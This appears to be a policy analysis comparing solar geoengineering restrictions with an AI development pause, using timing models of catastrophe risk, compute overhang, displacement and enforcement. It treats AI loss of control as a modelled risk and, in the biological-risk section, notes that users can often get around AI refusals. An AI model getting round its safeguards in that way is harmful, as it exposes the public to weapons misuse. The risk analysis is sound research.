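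Hartzmark and Shue use the best carbon tax to estimate how much geoengineering would weaken the incentive to cut emissions. If geoengineering could never stop, the best tax at 600 ppm would fall from $121 a tonne of carbon dioxide to $33, because extra emissions would no longer raise the temperature. The risk of termination restores part of the incentive, but the tax at the start of deployment is still 45% lower than it would be without geoengineering. Above about 665 ppm, the tax is higher than it would be without geoengineering, because each extra tonne would make a termination worse.

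By then the world has accumulated a lot of debt. The result also assumes that all countries tax carbon at the best rate, an assumption Hartzmark and Shue call optimistic. Real governments could benefit from the lower temperature for decades and never impose the higher tax.

Ending solar geoengineering safely requires removing carbon dioxide from the air. Geoengineering weakens the incentive to invent ways of doing this, but in the model it delays the breakthrough by only about a year, from 49 years to 50 on average. Removal is slow even after a breakthrough, because the model limits it to 15 billion tonnes a year, which lowers the concentration by 1.92 ppm annually. With no further emissions, it would take about 72 years to go from 650 ppm to 512 ppm, where the programme could safely end. If the risk of termination is 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one is about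 70%.

Hartzmark and Shue estimate that, with some continuing emissions, a world starting at 650 ppm has a 64% chance of ending safely if both fusion and cheap carbon removal are already available, and a 47% chance if neither is. Carbon removal alone may not be enough, because the carbon tax falls as removal succeeds and people then emit more. The case for using geoengineering to gain time therefore depends on the plan for using that time.

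### The case against these comparisons

Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) calls the choice between geoengineering and unchecked warming a false duality, because countries could also cut emissions faster, remove carbon or adapt. It adds that governments might deploy geoengineering for strategic reasons, such as to keep selling fossil fuels, and that a model of an ideal climate programme would miss the resulting dangers. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* argues that risk–risk analysis itself is likely to encourage excessive reliance on geoengineering.

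SRM360, in *Risk risk analysis moving beyond misunderstanding*, replies that analysts can use the method to compare many combinations of emissions cuts, carbon removal, adaptation and geoengineering, not just two options, and can include how each measure affects the others. That is a good defence of the method, and both economic models let emissions vary. But neither model compares geoengineering with putting the same political effort into faster cuts or better protection from heat, so the criticism still applies to their numbers.

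Averages can also hide who is harmed. Hartzmark and Shue measure the welfare of one representative household for the whole world, so a gain of 0.193% could include a disaster for a region that loses its rain. Legal Planet calls for analysts to show how the risks are distributed and whether the people at greatest risk have the most say. Better models could show the distribution, but that isn't the same as getting people's consent. Wewerinke-Singh and other supporters of a ban make this point in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) by distinguishing being consulted about geoengineering from having the power to refuse it. Evidence that a programme would reduce total harm doesn't establish that anyone has the right to impose it.

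Models can also make deployment look inevitable. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a vulnerable country will eventually start cooling the planet or pressure others into doing so. They cite estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10 billion to $20 billion at full scale, which many countries could afford. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. If that is right, deployment depends much more on the major powers, which could decide against it.

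Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change isn't dangerous enough to justify the remedy. It says that people have adapted well to gradual warming, and that climate change could plausibly become catastrophic only through termination shock, which would turn a slow change into a fast one. It also expects politicians to manufacture an emergency to justify deployment, since no clear threshold separates a real emergency from ordinary bad weather. The warning about false emergencies is persuasive, but the claim about catastrophe depends on dismissing the possibility that climate sensitivity is very high. Past adaptation to about 1.4°C of warming is weak evidence that people could adapt to 4°C or 5°C.

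### Existing and proposed restrictions

Most official proposals favor restriction. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit experiments. Later that year, the advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council recommended prohibiting the development of geoengineering and restricting outdoor experiments. In 2025, the German Environment Agency recommended an international non-use agreement and a ban in principle on field experiments. Hartzmark and Shue cite all three and, based on their results, challenge the presumption that preventing geoengineering would necessarily make people better off.

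The European Parliament called for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in December 2023, according to *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*. Africa's environment ministers have also called for a way to prevent its use, according to *Precaution Means Non-Use*. Pacific island states have helped defend a de facto moratorium under the UN biodiversity convention. In the United States, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned research and deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* reports that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to ban or restrict geoengineering or weather modification in the latest sessions, but only one became law. The federation blames much of this legislation on misinformation, including the belief that aircraft already secretly spray chemicals.

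In May 2026, the UN Environment Programme concluded that geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change. Its *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) still supports limited scientific research under globally coordinated oversight. Wewerinke-Singh and an international group of researchers replied in November that precaution rules out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but does not restrict ordinary climate research. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their central argument that only a large test could show how geoengineering would affect the climate, and that such a test would impose the risks it was meant to assess.

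### Whether restrictions reduce the dangers

A ban on deployment would eliminate termination shock if everyone obeyed it, but it would also remove a means of limiting extreme warming. If some country might break the ban, its effect on the risk of termination is uncertain too. If an international programme had a termination hazard of 0.5% a year and a lone country's programme had one of 4%, the chance of termination over 50 years would be 22% for the first and 86% for the second. A ban that prevented the international programme but not the lone one would lower the overall chance only if it made deployment about four times less likely. Termination of the lone programme might do less damage, though, because the programme would probably fail before it masked much warming. The case for a ban is much stronger if the Salata Institute's researcher is right about rogue players.

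A ban on research works less directly. It is meant to stop research from creating the funding, patents and expertise that make deployment easier. It might succeed, but anyone who deployed anyway would know less about side effects or how to stop safely. Hartzmark and Shue add that opponents should want research too, because a desperate country may hold back only if there is good evidence that geoengineering would hurt it more than warming would. Supporters of non-use reply that the biggest questions are political, such as who controls the temperature, and that experiments can't answer them. They are right about those questions, but the two economic models give different estimates of the damage from rapid warming, which researchers can study without releasing any particles. Banning only outdoor experiments would therefore sacrifice less knowledge than Florida's law or a ban on all research.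 A ban in one state does very little to reduce either danger, because a programme elsewhere would affect the whole planet.

A moratorium postpones deployment without ruling it out. In the main version of Hartzmark and Shue's model, it could cost almost nothing for a while, because deployment doesn't begin until the concentration has risen by 85 ppm. That takes about 28 years at 3 ppm a year, so a 25-year moratorium would not delay deployment. Compared with starting today, waiting costs about 0.135% of consumption in the model, but that figure leaves out every side effect of the extra years of cooling. A moratorium reduces the later risk of termination shock only if countries use the time to cut emissions. Otherwise, any later programme will have to mask more warming.

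Countries would also have to agree on solar geoengineering. *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* describes how Switzerland withdrew a proposal in 2019 after resistance from the United States and Saudi Arabia. In a later round of talks, negotiators cut the text down to a request for a paper on how countries might voluntarily share information, and even that was divisive.

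## Estimating what a delay in AI leaves people exposed to

An AI pause prolongs people's exposure to pandemics, wars and other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced. Whether the pause makes people safer overall depends on how much risk those dangers add each year and how much safer AI becomes in that time.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a given condition. The reference entry *State vs step risk* uses the example that an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year for it to happen. *Step risk* comes from making a transition and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The usual example is launching the first AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Background risk* here means the state risk from everything other than advanced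 AI.

A delay increases the background risk that people live through before the launch. It may also reduce the step risk of the launch, because researchers have more time to make the AI safe.

### When waiting reduces total risk

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turns this trade-off into a rule. The model assumes that a background catastrophe has a yearly hazard rate *h*, that launching AI carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, and that a successful launch ends all other dangers. If people launch after *t* years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

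e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting another year shrinks the first factor by a proportion of about *h*. It also increases the second factor if *p* falls. Waiting therefore reduces total risk as long as

(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) > *h*

In other words, the chance of a successful launch has to grow faster, in proportion, than background risk accumulates.

Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk is 10% today. Launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. If people wait ten years, they have a 99.0% chance of surviving until the launch, so the delay improves their overall chance of survival only if 0.990 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.90, where *p* is the AI risk at that point. AI risk must therefore fall below about 9.1%. The table shows how this threshold changes with other inputs.

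| Background risk a year | AI risk today: 1% | AI risk today: 10% | AI risk today: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.97% | 9.97% | 49.98% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.5% | Delay never pays | 5.4% | 47.4% |
| 1% | Delay never pays | 0.5% | 44.7% |

*The level that AI risk must fall below for a ten-year delay to reduce total risk.*

Delaying an AI is easier to justify when the AI is more dangerous, because there is more risk to remove and less to lose if another disaster strikes during the delay. For example, if launching the AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, a war that prevents the launch takes away only a 50% chance of survival.

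A high AI risk justifies a delay only if people can use the time to reduce it. If the risk is 50% and nobody can reduce it, waiting only adds the background risk of catastrophes such as pandemics and wars. In Binder's model, people should eventually launch even a very dangerous AI, because a background risk that never approaches zero is certain to cause a catastrophe in the end. That conclusion assumes that people can't make themselves safe from the background risk without AI, which is a lot to assume over thousands of years.

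The rule also gives the best time to launch. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year and background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait until AI risk is just under 1%. If AI risk starts at 10%, that takes about 22 years.

The calculation should include only the background risk that AI would remove. If a well-behaved AI would halve the hazard of 0.1% a year, the figure to use is 0.05% a year, and the ten-year delay reduces overall risk if it brings AI risk below 9.5%.

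Binder points out that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once AI risk fell to about 9%, even though humanity would do better to wait until it was below 1%. A new safety technique that cut AI risk from 15% to 8% could then backfire, because that government might launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

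### Estimates of background risk

The inputs to this rule are much harder to find than the rule itself. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes most of them from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

| Source of danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century |
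|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| AI | 1 in 10 |

McAleese counts the first five rows as state risks, which together come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. McAleese also guesses that an AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese thinks people could wait 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

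The human-made dangers in the next three rows are far larger, adding up to about 8% a century. McAleese, who calls them the strongest argument for hastening AI, treats them as step risks because they would come from inventing new technologies. AI might help people through those other transitions if it arrived first, but if it arrived last, people would have to survive all of them and then AI as well.

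McAleese compares this 8% with Ord's 10% for AI and finds it unclear whether delay would help. But the timing rule depends on how quickly the risks change, not on which total is larger. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% is about 0.09% a year. If AI risk is 50%, a year's delay would reduce total risk if it lowered AI risk by 0.05 percentage points, and McAleese guesses the reduction would be about 20 times that. On these numbers, short delays clearly reduce total risk, even with the other technologies included.

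Longer delays are harder to defend. Much of the danger would come from technologies that don't exist yet, so the yearly hazard would probably rise during a long pause. Safety research may also slow down once people have solved the easier problems. McAleese therefore favors slowing other dangerous technologies along with AI while speeding up protective ones, a policy called *differential technological development*. This would make a longer AI delay safer, but it requires far more international cooperation.

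All these estimates are weak. Ord's figures are one person's judgments, and nobody could have data on "unforeseen" dangers. The evidence is best for natural risks, because humans and other mammals have a long record of surviving them. One analysis of that record puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. No comparable evidence exists for engineered pandemics, which affect the result far more.

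The estimates of AI risk are no better. McAleese cites one survey of experts in which the average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 18%, and another in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The one-point yearly improvement is a guess, equivalent to assuming that researchers need about 50 years to make AI safe. McAleese replies that rough figures are good enough when risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the 300-fold gap, which would narrowly survive a tenfold error in both inputs, but such errors could eliminate the 20-fold gap.

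The figures also leave out disasters that people would recover from. Including those would raise the background rate, but it would also mean counting AI disasters that kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book found it fairly clear that the state risks of life before advanced AI were low relative to the step risk of AI. He has since written a paper much more favourable to developing AI quickly, mainly because it counts different things.

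### Why stopping technological progress is not safe

Most of the danger in Ord's table comes from technology, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping all technological development is not the safest choice once any dangerous technology exists. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may well be high. If the world is growing more slowly than that, faster growth reduces total risk as well as making people richer.

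Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a fuller explanation in an earlier version of the paper. They first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The world passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard rate. The total risk from a level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving through the levels twice as fast halves the total. If the world stops at one level forever, the hazard never goes away and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

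They illustrate this by imagining a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such setbacks happened enough times, one of the standoffs would end in catastrophe.

The benefit of moving faster can be small. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and rises by 2% annually. A sudden leap that skips ten years of this hazard raises the chance of long-term survival from roughly 65% by about 0.7 percentage points.

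Growth can also make people safer by making them richer. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more to them, so they will give up more income for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". The hazard may therefore rise as people invent dangerous things, then fall once they are rich enough to pay for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

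According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of this model made risk depend on consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the newer model, in which risk depends directly on technology, withstands this criticism. The newer model still relies on governments eventually choosing to pay for safety.

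Acceleration can increase total risk under several conditions:

- **Protection doesn't keep up.** If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their own fixed schedule, people face each new danger with weaker defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which such an acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.
- **Rushing makes development more dangerous.** Some risks come from developing a technology, not from having it. If running two experiments at once is riskier than running them one after the other, faster growth can increase the total. If the risk is the same either way, speed makes no difference.
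- **Governments fail badly for a long time.** Growth makes people richer, but that only helps if they use the money for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that governments currently spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes.

If all the risk came from development and none from existing technology, stopping completely would be safest. The newer version of the paper combines both kinds of risk. In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the danger of rushing can limit the safest growth rate, but that this rate "remains positive" as long as existing technology poses any risk.

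Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely. The safest rate of progress could be above zero but below today's. Their model also concerns technology as a whole, whereas an AI pause temporarily stops one technology while others continue. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

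The measure of risk covers the whole future, so an acceleration can make the next few decades more dangerous and still improve humanity's long-term chances. People who care mostly about those decades might reasonably reject such an acceleration.

### Whether AI would raise biological risk first

Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger in Ord's table apart from AI, and much of the case against delay therefore depends on AI preventing them. The online essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI would at first increase this danger. If so, a pause would initially delay that increase, and only later delay the protection AI could provide.

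According to the essay, nobody in 2026 knows enough biology to create a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI will speed up biological research, and it seems impossible to advance the whole science without also teaching people the dangerous parts. The knowledge would therefore spread even if every AI system refused to help make weapons. But users can often get around such refusals, and some developer will probably release a system with weaker ones.

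Suppose human scientists would learn how to make such a pathogen within a century. If AI did a century of research in a decade, somebody could make one by 2036. Governments would have much less time to notice the danger and respond.

The essay argues that AI could remove the danger completely only by controlling what every scientist does, either by itself or on behalf of a government. The dangerous period lasts from when AI speeds up biology until someone has that control. This period would be shortest if AI advanced extremely fast, but researchers would then have the least time to make the AI safe.

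This changes the timing calculation. The danger during that period comes with the arrival of AI, so it belongs with the step risk, and launching sooner doesn't avoid it. Suppose the launch carries a 10% risk of losing control, and the hazard is 0.5% a year for the ten years after it. The combined step risk is 1 − 0.90 × e^(−0.05), or 14.4%. If people used a ten-year delay to build better defences and cut the later hazard to 0.3% a year, the delay would reduce total risk even with a background risk of 0.1% a year and no progress on controlling AI.

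Several readers of the essay disagreed. One objected that it assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the work of managing the danger, citing cybersecurity, where Anthropic's model Mythos can find security flaws and defenders with a short head start can fix them first. Another agreed that defence has the advantage in computing but thought biology looked much worse, partly because the United States seems less prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19. This reader also suspected that some governments have long been able to engineer a world-ending pathogen. If so, the main danger from AI is that it would give small groups the same ability.

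A third reader thought people could direct AI towards monitoring and defence, as well as choosing how fast to develop it. Systems that watch for early signs of an outbreak might make the dangerous period much safer without anyone having to control all of science.

The essay makes a strong case that AI will increase annual biological risk for a while, but it doesn't show that the total risk will be higher. It accepts that the risk in 2036 with AI may be no greater than the risk in 2126 without it. If people will eventually learn to make such pathogens anyway, a pause only postpones the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning would favour getting through the dangerous period quickly.

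That reasoning fails if protection can't keep up, and biological defences take a long time to put in place. Developers can send out a software fix in days, but vaccines need trials and factories, and better ventilation requires renovating many buildings. A pause could therefore reduce biological risk if people used it to prepare. Otherwise, they would face much the same danger later.

### Counting future generations or only people alive now

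So far, the calculation has included only the chance that humanity survives. It leaves out people who die of cancer or old age during a delay, when AI might have cured them. Bostrom weighs those deaths very differently in his two papers.

Bostrom's 2003 argument counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that more than ten trillion potential human lives could be lost for each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies. Despite this estimate, he concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it.

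If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about the same. Because the future may be longer than a billion years, Bostrom concluded that the one-point reduction was worth a delay of over ten million years. This doesn't mean that people should wait that long, since background risk would accumulate in the meantime. On this view, the harm from a delay comes almost entirely from background risk, as in Binder's model.

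The 2026 paper counts only people alive now. Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People today have about 40 years left to live on average. If AI cured ageing, their yearly risk of death might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

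(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also works out how long people should wait. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and that AI risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula gives the following waits for people who want the longest expected life.

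| AI risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Long waits make sense only when AI is very dangerous and safety research makes moderate progress. Waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Some of the recommended launches are extremely dangerous. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the recommended wait is 8.8 years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone would die.

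Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 11 years because people who care less about the distant future have less reason to hurry towards very long lives. In his model, people should launch sooner if life afterwards is much better as well as longer, but later if each additional year of life is worth less to them than the one before, as it probably is to most people. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that the extinction risk people should tolerate depends strongly on how quickly additional benefits lose their value.

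Another version separates the time before anyone can build such an AI from the time between building and launching it. Researchers would probably learn fastest just after the system was built, because they could study it directly and use it in their own research. The best plan is then often to develop the AI quickly and pause for a few months or years before launching it, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on advanced AI would justify a much longer wait, since most people alive today could survive the delay.

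People's interests also conflict. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during even a short pause, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often have less time left to live.

Assuming that 2.5% of people die each year exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population a year. The model's rate is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young enough to survive the next few decades. Whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year, so the lower figure is the right one for a short pause.

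The next table applies these different levels of harm from delay to the same AI, whose risk is 10% today and falls by 10% of its current level each year.

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | AI risk at the best launch time | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 0.03% | 56 years |
| Humanity's survival, with all of Ord's non-AI risks (rounded) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years |
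| People alive now, at the actual death rate | 0.76% | 6% | About 5 years |
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 10% | None |

The best wait ranges from zero to 56 years, although the assumptions about AI are the same in every row. Two people could therefore agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer, but still disagree about whether to pause it.

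### Objections to counting only people alive now

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's policy conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom considers only people who already exist and measures their interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also care about future generations. Häggström expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000.

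Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives and friends. He thinks old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't mention consent. As with geoengineering, calculating average benefits can't answer this objection.

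Häggström also suspects that Bostrom can disown the recommendations whenever critics attack them, by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has been fairly open about considering only one view. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the view that counts future generations too, but left it out for length and might never return to it. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he doesn't necessarily endorse counting only existing people. He thinks this may be one part of a more plausible view, and is worth studying separately for that reason. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a policymaker who reads only the surgery analogy could easily miss that the paper's recommendations depend on one moral view.

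Another reader objected to the formula itself. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the formula gives the same value to two plans. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone a very long life. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and extends the lives of the other 3%. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive to have descendants.

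Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The later models include some of the factors the formula leaves out. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. And a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some people consider unfair in itself.

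The first reply is correct, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, such as the launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing. It might excuse a government that fails to stop AI development, but a company that launches a system despite expecting that risk does more than allow technology to advance.

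Most people probably care about both existing people and humanity's future, so they need a way to weigh one against the other. In a separate online debate, one participant guessed that common-sense morality would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay, while another suspected the figure was closer to one point. If the risk from AI is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first estimate implies waiting about 22 years and the second implies launching within about six months.

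## Judging whether an AI pause would backfire

Somebody has to impose a pause, enforce it and eventually lift it, and each of these steps can cause harm. The timing models leave this out, because they treat the arrival of advanced AI as a date that people can choose. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities for them, and notes that a campaign could also do good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

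People who want to slow AI down share some of these worries. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. One comment beside the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

These harms differ from the harms of waiting, which would occur even if the same delay happened by accident because the science was harder than people expected. People would still die of diseases that AI might have cured, so those deaths are a harm of waiting. But nobody would have to inspect data centres, and careful companies wouldn't stand still while careless ones went ahead. By this test, only one item on Bostrom's list, longer exposure to existing dangers, is clearly a harm of waiting. At least four others could happen without a pause. For example, if people ignore calls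 for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to later warnings.

### Faster progress after a pause

A pause stops developers from training more capable systems, but chip makers keep building better chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use these improvements at once. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, so people have less time to find the faults in each system before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers call the unused capacity a *compute overhang* (*compute* means computing power).

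In 2023, critics of a pause pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. They expected governments not to restrict chip development, because so many other industries need chips.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading AI company whose compute doubles every six months. Without a pause, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, its compute quadruples. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the company restarts at twice the speed. Gan's formula implies it then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause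 delays the final system by only about five months.

In the model, this catch-up lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. Half of the danger is state risk, which comes from having a system in operation. A faster company faces less of it because it spends less time with each system. The other half is step risk, which comes from each increase in capabilities, and Gan assumes it is the same at any speed.

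People who worry about an overhang reject that assumption. On Gan's figures, the pause would raise the total risk if haste made each increase in capability more than about 25% more dangerous on average. With a pause, the company covers the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, 35% to 42% faster than it would have without one. A moderate effect of haste would therefore be enough to raise the total risk, and nobody has measured that effect. A pause in which nobody learns anything also raises the risk if it starts after about month 13, because the system already in use is too dangerous to keep running for another year.

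The overhang matters much less for short pauses. After a six-week pause, the company in Gan's model would have about 17% more compute and do research about 8% faster. After a long pause, a government could make developers phase in the extra compute. The 2023 critics doubted that politicians would manage this in an orderly way, and noted that progress would still be faster than normal for a while.

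Another option is to restrict the use of new systems instead of their training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new version for a fixed period before using it in their own work. Because training continues, this avoids the kind of overhang in which better methods pile up while training is on hold.

### A shift to less careful developers

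A pause binds only the companies that obey it. Researchers and investors can move to companies that don't, and a less careful developer may then build the first extremely capable AI. The 2023 critics expected the researchers least concerned about safety to leave first, perhaps by working remotely for foreign laboratories. Bostrom adds that a national security exemption could shift the work to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

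Some invented figures show how much displacement a pause can tolerate. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe today and would have a 10% chance after a pause. A careless rival's AI has a 40% chance, and without a pause the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk without a pause is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

The pause reduces this risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 40%, four times what it was. But if the pause lowered the risk from the careful company's AI only slightly, to 18%, it would backfire once the rival's chance of finishing first rose above about 18%. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when a pause does little to improve safety.

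A leading AI company that paused alone could soon lose its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A law requiring every American company to pause would stop them from overtaking one another, but it wouldn't bind China.

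Spreading AI development across more laboratories could be harmful even if the newcomers were just as careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and its AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to worry about a pause that replaces a few large laboratories with many small or hidden ones.

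One good reply to concerns about China is that an American slowdown would slow China too, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of better American ones, and they may steal American models and methods, so less capable American models would give them less to copy. This effect lasts only while China is behind, so it supports a short pause better than a long one.

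The other reply is that the United States has much more compute than China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the ratio at about nine to one and argues that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and make faster progress. Parrack considers ways this argument could fail, such as China pooling its compute when American companies can't, or the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China collapsing.

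But a country that has stopped can benefit from its extra compute only if it restarts in time, so it must know how far its rival has got. Sprinting to regain the lead would also involve the rapid progress that makes an overhang dangerous. Parrack's argument therefore supports a slowdown better than a full stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) similarly thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position, but is more open to adjusting the speed of development.

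### Power created by enforcement

At first, a government could enforce a pause by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. Enforcement gets harder as training becomes cheaper. Critics noted in 2023 that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months.

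If both trends held for the most capable AI, with the price of computing halving every 2.5 years, the cost of training a given system would halve about every seven months. A system that cost $100 million today would cost $1 million in less than four years. With cheaper chips alone, it would take about 17 years. The second trend is very uncertain. A pause that also restricted research would probably slow it, but such a pause would require policing what researchers publish.

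As the cost of building advanced AI falls, inspectors have to watch more people and might eventually need to monitor ordinary computers. Countries would also have to stop one another from cheating, and might go to war over a suspected violation. Critics feared that a ban lasting many decades would need something close to a world government with a global police force. Such a government might become a permanent tyranny, which many of them consider an existential catastrophe in itself.

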